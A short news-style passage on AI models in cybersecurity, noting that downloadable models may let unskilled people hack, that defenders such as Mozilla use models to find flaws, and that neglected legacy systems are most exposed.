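
Downloadable models trail the best hosted ones by about four months on general tests. The gap in hacking may be longer, but an individual can probably already download a model about as capable as the one in the April report, or will be able to soon, and won't need to know much about hacking to use it.

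Owners of computer systems can use the same models. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, Mozilla credited Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, with finding 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in one Firefox release. In October Australian agencies took several government websites offline for repairs after researchers used AI to find holes in a widely used programming language. So a well-run bank may become harder to break into, even as agents improve. The systems at risk are neglected ones, such as an old statistics portal or a forum run by two volunteers. Australia has since told its agencies to list their legacy systems, according to Bot Mutiny.
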